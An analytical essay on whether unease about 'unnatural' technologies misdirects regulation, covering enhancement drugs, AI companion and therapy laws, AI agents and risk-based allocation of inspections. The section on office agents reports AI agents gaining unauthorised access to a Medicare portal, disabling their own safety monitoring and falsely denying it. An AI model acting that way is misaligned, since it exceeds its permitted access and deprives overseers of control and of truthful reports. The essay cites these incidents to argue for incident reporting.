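The FDA can approve drugs for people who are not ill, and it has approved contraceptives, injections to smooth wrinkles and a drug that lengthens eyelashes. But the maker of a cognitive enhancer must name a use, show in trials that the drug works for it, and show that the benefits outweigh the risks. A slightly higher score on a memory test may not justify side effects in a healthy person. A company also has less reason to run expensive trials in healthy people when doctors can already prescribe an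 approved drug off-label.

The FDA first approved modafinil for narcolepsy in 1998 and later for sleepiness caused by shift work, a condition that many people would regard as a normal response to working at night. In 2010 the European Medicines Agency recommended limiting the drug to narcolepsy because it thought the rare but serious skin reactions and psychiatric side effects outweighed the benefits in other conditions. Both agencies were judging the same artificial molecule, so its unnaturalness does not explain why they differed.

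Study drugs also fall under laws on addictive substances. The United States restricts methylphenidate much more tightly than modafinil because it considers methylphenidate more likely to be abused. Measured harm explains these rules fairly well, but nobody sells a natural drug of the same strength and danger, so there is no direct test of whether regulators would restrict one less.

### AI companions and AI therapists

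New York and California have regulated chatbots to prevent suicide and deception and to protect children. Nearly everyone in Eriksson's study called robot romance unnatural, and legislators who shared that reaction would instead have started by restricting romantic chatbots for everyone.

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements on suicide. For users known to be minors, it also requires reminders to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. Neither law prohibits adults from having romantic relationships with chatbots.

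The suicides of Sewell Setzer, 14, and Adam Raine, 16, shaped the debate in California. Their parents blamed chatbots and sued. Two lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, but child safety explains the text of the law much better than unnaturalness does. Industry pressure may have kept the law from going further. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that technology companies had opposed. He said it might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

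AI therapy faces tougher laws. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000. Therapists can still use AI for paperwork. A few months earlier, Utah passed a lighter law that requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the use of their users' data.

The Illinois law does not cover peer support or self-help materials. Eriksson's participants made a similar distinction, as they thought an AI psychologist was much riskier than AI emotional support, though less unnatural.

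Professional interests may also have played a part, since the state's association of social workers supported the bill. The ban also covers chatbots that work. In a randomised trial of 210 adults by Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025), symptoms of depression fell more among users of a therapy chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. However, researchers monitored the chatbot's messages throughout, so the trial does not show that Therabot is safe without supervision.

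### AI personhood and marriage

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) denied legal personhood to AI in the same laws that denied it to animals and to parts of the natural environment. Campaigners had been trying to win legal rights for rivers and lakes. Because these laws exclude nature as well as AI, they can hardly be meant to defend the natural against the artificial, even though bills on AI personhood seem the most likely to express a feeling about what is natural, given that no AI system is in a position to claim rights. The laws do protect the special status of human beings, which some people may regard as sacred.

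Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, goes further. Its original version declares AI systems non-sentient and bars them from marrying, owning property or running a company. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told a local television station that he wanted to stop AI from taking on a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone. The bill also makes owners and developers responsible for harm their systems cause. Accountability therefore explains most of the bill, but the marriage clause may be there mainly to express disapproval of a relationship seen as unnatural, since existing marriage law already excluded software and the clause has little practical effect.

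### Rules for AI agents

Legislators accepted software that acts for people long before today's AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form binding contracts even if no person reviewed the terms. The rule was written for much simpler programs, but it can also apply to an AI agent that buys groceries.

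Later rules mostly settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented anyone sued over harm from an AI system they developed, modified or used from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay those duties. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is for, so a fairly simple scoring program can face stricter rules than an agent that handles someone's email.

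Automated trading has had specific rules for longer. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required brokers with direct access to the markets to use controls that block erroneous orders. In 2012 faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls. Regulators restrict automated trading because it can do a lot of damage, even though few of Eriksson's participants found it unnatural.

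### What a list of laws cannot establish

These laws were chosen because they bear on naturalness, and a different selection could support a different conclusion. The selection also leaves out bills that failed and technologies that nobody tried to regulate. With eight or nine kinds of law and at least five possible explanations, it is easy to find a plausible reason for each law after the fact.

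The reasons legislators give are also uncertain evidence of their motives. A senator who wants to protect ranchers may talk about safety because admitting to protectionism could help opponents challenge the law in court. A senator who finds cultivated meat disgusting may talk about jobs because that sounds more serious. Legislators can vote for the same bill for different reasons, so a law may have no single motive.

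A better study would cover every bill, passed or failed, on a set of technologies in all 50 states. Researchers would measure how unnatural and risky each state's residents found each technology before the debate began, and record lobbying, known injuries and the size of the affected industries. They could then test whether perceived unnaturalness predicted which bills passed among technologies with similar risks and lobbying. Cultivated meat would be a good first case because many states have considered nearly identical bills and reached different decisions.

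## Whether the preference sends oversight to the wrong places

Even if a study of every state's bills found that legislators restrict whatever feels unnatural, it would not show that they were wrong to. Inspectors, money and legislative time are limited, so attention to one technology usually leaves less for others. Unease about unnatural things distorts oversight if it keeps effort on one technology when shifting some of that effort to another would prevent more of what the public, on reflection, wants to prevent.

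By this standard, a technology can get more oversight than its measured harm seems to deserve without that oversight being misdirected. The oversight may be keeping the harm low, or inspectors may be able to do little about the dangers that get less attention. The public may also care about more than injuries and losses, such as the integrity of the human body. Whether that concern deserves public money depends partly on whether repugnance can be evidence that something is wrong.

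### Repugnance as evidence

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, the American physician and bioethicist Leon Kass called for a ban on cloning humans. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) grants that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. His examples include incest between a father and a consenting daughter, sex with animals and mutilating a corpse. Someone who says incest is wrong only because of the genetic risks of inbreeding seems to have missed most of what is wrong with it. Kass concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition has the burden of proof.

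Kass also gives reasons that people can examine without sharing his revulsion. He argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity, make having children more like manufacturing them, and be an unethical experiment on the child. Used this way, repugnance is a good reason to check whether something is wrong, but it does not prove that something is.

People can feel repugnance at things that aren't wrong, which is a serious problem for Kass's view. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and many opponents called such marriages unnatural. Kass argued in 1972 that new reproductive technologies would undermine marriage, and most Americans have since come to accept IVF. He can reply that acceptance does not make something right. But he offers no reliable way to tell wise repugnance from prejudice before considering the arguments, so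 legislators cannot simply defer to the feeling.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that people prefer natural things partly because they prefer things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. They describe a study in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their own service and 5.8% chose the first group's.

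To see how the test works, suppose a safe, affordable treatment would raise everyone's intelligence by the equivalent of three IQ points. A critic thinks this would make the world worse, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons.

1. Reverse the proposal, and ask her whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence by three points.
2. If she says that this would also be bad, she is committed to thinking that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
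3. Ask her why. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and few of them would be a peak of this kind, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one.
4. If she can't give a good reason, suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present level.

For the third step, let g(x) be how good the consequences are when average intelligence is x. If g is smooth, raising intelligence by a small amount d changes the outcome by about d × g′(x), where g′(x) is the slope of g at x, and lowering it by d changes the outcome by about −d × g′(x). If one change hurts, the other should therefore help, unless x is at or very near a peak, where the slope is about zero and both can hurt. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak.

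Some objections to changing a human trait pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. They think it reasonable to leave height alone, because making everyone four inches taller would mean redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Concern for equality can also favor the present level, since society becomes less equal if someone of average welfare becomes either much better off or much worse off.

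Bostrom and Ord add a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with the costs and risks of change. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence. Scientists can offset the damage exactly with a safe, permanent gene therapy, and most people would want them to. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop this. Yet the result is the same as if scientists had enhanced a healthy population, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for enhancement is strong even without the poison.

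Neither version has much force against a purity intuition. Someone who thinks electrodes defile the brain can consistently reject both an implant that improves memory and one that worsens it, because her objection to the electrodes doesn't depend on what level of memory is best. Bostrom and Ord restrict their argument to consequences and leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons. They also note that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the test, because he objects to parents designing their children and seems to think parents already have too much influence over them.

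### When caution is reasonable

Bostrom has also argued that suspicion of tampering with nature is sometimes justified. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the human body is a complicated system that scientists don't understand well, and that attempts to change it often fail or backfire. The paper cites estimates that medical care causes 2–4% of deaths in the United States. If doctors do so much harm while trying to repair the body, improving a healthy one should be even harder.

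"The Wisdom of Nature", by Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, suggests asking of any proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved that way. A good answer may be that conditions have changed, that evolution favoured reproduction over the things people value, or that evolution had no way of producing the trait. For example, the brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. More mental energy would have required more food, which was scarce in the past but is now easy for most people to get. The case for using modafinil to sleep less is weaker, because sleep does more than save energy, and scientists do not fully understand its other functions.

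Both interventions are artificial, so a general suspicion of unnatural things does not help a regulator distinguish them. Bostrom and Sandberg's question is more useful because it identifies what might go wrong. It applies less directly to AI agents, which do not alter an evolved body, but office routines also develop by trial and error. A company that replaces a clerk with an agent may lose a safeguard that nobody wrote down, such as the clerk's habit of phoning a supplier whose bank details have changed.

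People may also have good reason to keep something they value even when a replacement would be better. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that a bias towards existing things of value can be fully rational. He gives the example of Coca-Cola, which in 1985 replaced its drink with one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected to losing the old drink, not to the taste of the new one. Clarke (2016) thinks that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies to fewer cases than they believed, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. A citizen who votes to protect human nature because she values it as it is, much as she might value an old town centre, is therefore not necessarily confused.

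Valuing something is a reason to give it some weight, but it doesn't settle how much. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, examines the stronger claim that the case against enhancement is so decisive that nobody needs to weigh the benefits. He thinks harm to other people supports this claim better than unnaturalness does. For instance, a drug that helped soldiers forget might make atrocities easier to repeat. But enhancement could also benefit other people, perhaps by speeding up research on pandemics or climate change, so even these harms have to be weighed against the benefits.

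Douglas also considers a strong precautionary principle, which rejects any policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its benefits. Refusing enhancement may carry serious risks too, so the principle can reject every option. In *Precautions against What?* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the principle often seems to give clear guidance only because some risks come to mind more easily than others. A legislator who sincerely wants to be careful may then guard against the most vivid risks.

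### From a complaint to an agency's budget

Unease affects oversight in stages. Somebody complains, reporters cover the story, legislators hold a hearing or pass a bill, and an agency gets new duties and perhaps money to carry them out. Vivid risks have an advantage at every stage. For example, it is easier for a television crew to film a lonely man talking to a robot than an AI agent paying a forged invoice.

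Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how such concern can reinforce itself. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a risk, the more likely it seems, which leads them to talk about it more. Some people join in because they assume others know something they don't, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Others join in to win approval or avoid criticism, which they call a reputational cascade.

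An informational cascade can mislead people who are all reasoning sensibly. In a hypothetical example, residents at a public meeting take turns saying whether they think a new robot is dangerous. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced trusts her own clue. If the first two residents say the robot is dangerous, a third whose clue suggests it is safe has two clues against one, so she also says it is dangerous. Everyone after her says the same, whatever their own clues suggest, so the other residents never learn what those clues were.

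Suppose the robot is safe. The chance that the first two clues are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that they are both right is 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two speakers start again. A wrong cascade is therefore a quarter as likely as a right one, and a long meeting will end with the wrong conclusion about one time in five. If a hundred residents wrote down their clues before anyone spoke, the majority would almost never be wrong.

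Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to set off cascades to advance an agenda, whether activists, companies or officials. They stress that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. Their theory does not give unnatural things any special role. A strange or disturbing technology may plausibly make a more memorable story and so start more cascades, but there is much less evidence for that than for the availability heuristic itself.

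Budgets can also outlast the concern that created them. Morgenstern (1987), who directed the Office of Policy Analysis at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes this in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*. Established programmes had staff, data and outside supporters to defend them, while a new problem had little supporting evidence because nobody had paid to collect it. Officials mostly argued over small increases and cuts, and seldom asked whether most of a programme's money would do more good elsewhere.

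### What the EPA found in 1987

EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987) examined whether the agency was spending its effort on the right risks. As Morgenstern explains, it assessed 31 environmental problems for cancer, other health risks, ecological damage and "welfare effects", such as damage to materials or visibility. The participants did not combine the four kinds of risk or decide which mattered most. They assessed the risk that remained under existing controls because they wanted to know what work the agency still had to do.

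The results did not match the agency's priorities. GAO said in a later review that the officials had judged hazardous waste sites a relatively low risk, even though the sites received extensive public attention and federal money. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental campaign newsletter, listed the levels of public concern that the EPA had taken from opinion polls. The table combines the two accounts.

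| Problem | Public concern | Officials' view of the risk | Attention and federal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | High | Relatively low | Extensive |
| Pesticides | Medium | Greater | Far less |
| Indoor air pollution | Low | Greater | Far less |

The newsletter also reports that the EPA concluded that its own programmes followed public sentiment more closely than measured risk. This is good evidence of a link between public concern and oversight effort, but it does not show which came first. Spending on waste sites could have made people think the sites were dangerous.

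Naturalness fits part of the pattern. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses, is natural, unlike a leaking drum of industrial chemicals. The EPA estimated at the time that radon caused between 5,000 and 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year. But the public also had little concern about consumer products and global warming, both of which come from human activity. Blame and choice may explain more. Residents could blame a company for dumping waste near their homes and could not easily avoid the waste, while EPA Journal (1987) described advice on radon that was meant to help people make their own decisions.

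The mismatch also does not prove that the EPA was wasting money. According to the newsletter, the agency pointed out that some risks may have been low because its programmes kept them low. Morgenstern says that the study deliberately left out how easily the agency could reduce each risk, and whether people took it voluntarily or bore it unfairly. Inspectors' time is poorly spent on a large risk that they cannot reduce. Morgenstern also admits that scientists had no agreed way to compare birth defects with stomach illness, or dead fish with birds that fail to breed, so the experts' assessment also depended partly on values.

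### An invented allocation

Suppose an agency has 100 inspector-hours a year to divide between a companion robot and a purchasing agent, an AI agent that orders and pays for a company's supplies. All the figures below are invented.

| | Companion robot | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public objections | 80% | 20% |
| Number in use | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a harmful incident per year | 1% | 0.4% |
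| Average harm per incident | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Hours if divided by public objection | 80 | 20 |
| Hours if divided by expected harm | 20 | 80 |

Expected harm is the number in use multiplied by the chance of an incident and the average harm per incident. Each robot is more likely to cause an incident than each agent, and its incidents are worse, but agents cause four times as much harm in total because there are many more of them. Splitting the hours according to expected harm therefore reverses the allocation.

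Suppose that h hours of inspection prevent a share h/(h + 50) of a product's harm, so that 50 hours prevent half of it and 150 hours prevent three-quarters. Allocating the hours according to public objection then prevents about $176,000 of harm a year, about $99,000 less than the $275,000 prevented by allocating them according to expected harm.

This advantage depends on inspections working equally well for both products. If the agent's software were so hard to examine that inspectors needed 1,000 hours to prevent half of its harm, the objection-based split would prevent about $69,000 of harm and the harm-based split about $58,000. The agency should assign its hours where they would prevent the most harm, even if that means spending fewer on the product that causes more of it.

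Rare disasters matter even more. Suppose the robots also contribute to one suicide every ten years. US agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million, so this would add $1.3 million a year to the robots' expected harm. The robots should then get about 78 of the 100 hours, almost exactly their share when hours were allocated by public objection. An agency with only a few years of records might have no such death in its data, and would then confidently choose the wrong split.

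### Agents that do office work

The preference for natural things seems most likely to leave a gap in the oversight of ordinary office agents. Eriksson's participants found AI for office tasks highly acceptable, and few called even financial agents unnatural. Yet by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

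In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

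The nineteen cases show that a system can seem unremarkable and still gain access it should not have, or interfere with the controls meant to catch it. They do not show how often this happens, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the total does not show how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. A company that looks hard for misbehaviour and reports it will also seem worse than one that does neither.

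The Medicare breach also shows a weakness in relying on complaints. Australians could not object to a breach they had not heard about, and their government did not know about it for about three months. People may neglect agents more because the agents' work is out of sight than because it feels natural. A duty to report incidents promptly would fix that, but greater public comfort with robots would not.

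Implants receive much closer scrutiny before anyone uses them, whereas California's law on autonomous AI applies only after harm has occurred. But brain surgery can kill a patient, so this contrast is weak evidence of naturalness bias.

### Headbands and memory supplements

Worn devices escape much of the scrutiny that implants receive. For physical risks this mostly makes sense, because someone can take off a headband in a second, while removing an electrode may require another operation. But a popular headband could collect signals from a million brains, far more than any implant trial, and collecting data from outside the skull doesn't make it less sensitive. If regulators rely only on medical rules to control neurotechnology, they may pay too little attention to the devices with the most users. Privacy laws that cover both kinds of device partly fill this gap.

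Memory supplements are a clearer problem. For *Five Unapproved Drugs Found in Cognitive Enhancement Supplements* (2021), Pieter Cohen and colleagues tested ten products and found five drugs the FDA had not approved, with up to four in a single product. Three-quarters of the labelled quantities they could check were wrong, and some users could have taken about four times a normal medical dose. They looked for products that listed drugs of this type, so the results do not show how common the problem is among supplements in general.

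Several of these drugs are synthetic, so they escaped scrutiny because their makers sold them as supplements, not because they were natural. Supplements' reputation as natural may still help keep the rules lenient, since people who assume a product is gentle have little reason to demand inspections. Industry lobbying would have the same effect. To separate the two causes, researchers could tell some voters that many supplements contain synthetic drugs and see whether their support for stricter rules rises.

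### Evidence against a general distortion

The public is often warier of dangerous uses of technology than of harmless ones. Eriksson's participants gave their lowest rating to AI that decides whether to launch weapons, and they accepted agents less as the stakes rose. Oversight based on their ratings would therefore give weapons far more attention than harmless oddities like apologizing to a chatbot.

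Governments do not always act on such concerns. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on lethal autonomous weapons, but its resolutions are not binding. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. People already see the danger of these weapons, so teaching them to ignore unnaturalness would not improve oversight. The obstacles are military interests and the limits of the EU's powers.

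Legislators are also giving agents more attention, as the planned measures in Australia show. If that continues, any gap in oversight caused by agents' ordinary appearance may be temporary. But Australia's plans followed a breach, and waiting for incidents is a risky way to set priorities because a later one could be much worse.

AI companions may deserve some of the scrutiny that their strangeness attracts. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Together with the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides, the result justifies monitoring companions, but it doesn't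 establish how much harm they do.

### Remedies

A risk-based trigger starts an inspection or review when a system crosses a stated threshold, whether it seems strange or ordinary. For AI agents, the threshold might be access to health records, permission to spend more than a set amount, or the ability to change the software that monitors them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that attempts to single out "enhancement technologies" for special oversight will fail, so the trigger for enhancement has to depend on how people use a technology.

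Workplace safety offers some of the best evidence for directing inspectors by risk. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of about 9%. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the highest predicted number of injuries.

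These estimates come from a simulation based on past inspections, and employers might behave differently if they knew the new rule. The estimates also depend on years of injury records, and AI regulators have no comparable data on agents. Voluntary disclosures like OpenAI's are a poor substitute because the most careless companies may disclose the least. Regulators would need compulsory incident reports before they could target oversight precisely.

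Comparative risk ranking addresses the same problem across a whole agency. The EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), by the agency's scientific advisers, followed up the 1987 study and proposed that the agency target its efforts according to risk. GAO found that about a dozen environmental statutes, each with its own standards, left the EPA little freedom to move effort from one problem to another. The EPA also cannot use a ranking to redirect money that Congress has already committed.

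The evidence that people can produce sensible rankings is better than the evidence that agencies follow them. Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, asked 218 risk managers to rank risks at a fictional school. The managers ranked the risks directly and also said how much weight they gave to features such as the number of deaths. The two methods gave fairly consistent results, and different groups produced similar rankings. But the participants were professionals with no real budget at stake, and they agreed less about a set of risks chosen to be harder to compare.

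Kuran and Sunstein propose protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and giving everyone easy access to scientific information about risks. This protection could stop a cascade from changing how the budget is spent, but it could also make it easier for officials to ignore a real danger that residents noticed first, or to treat their own values as science. For example, experts can estimate how many people a companion robot will injure, but they have no special authority on whether a society should want people to fall in love with one.

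Deliberative panels give ordinary citizens time and evidence to consider questions like that, and they can affect real decisions. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr et al., 2003) describes meetings that Texas electricity companies held between 1996 and 1998, at which the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies then used the results in their plans. Texas later became a leader in wind power, though state law and falling costs also contributed.

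Deliberation does not always reduce opposition. In 2003, in a British public debate called GM Nation?, 77 people met to discuss GM crops, spent about two weeks learning about them and met again. They became more worried about most of the risks but more open to possible benefits for medicine and poor countries. If they had only been reacting to a word that sounded unnatural, more information should have calmed them. A panel on companion robots might likewise ask for stricter rules. The agency could then enforce those rules and still divide its remaining inspector-hours according to how much harm each hour is likely to prevent.
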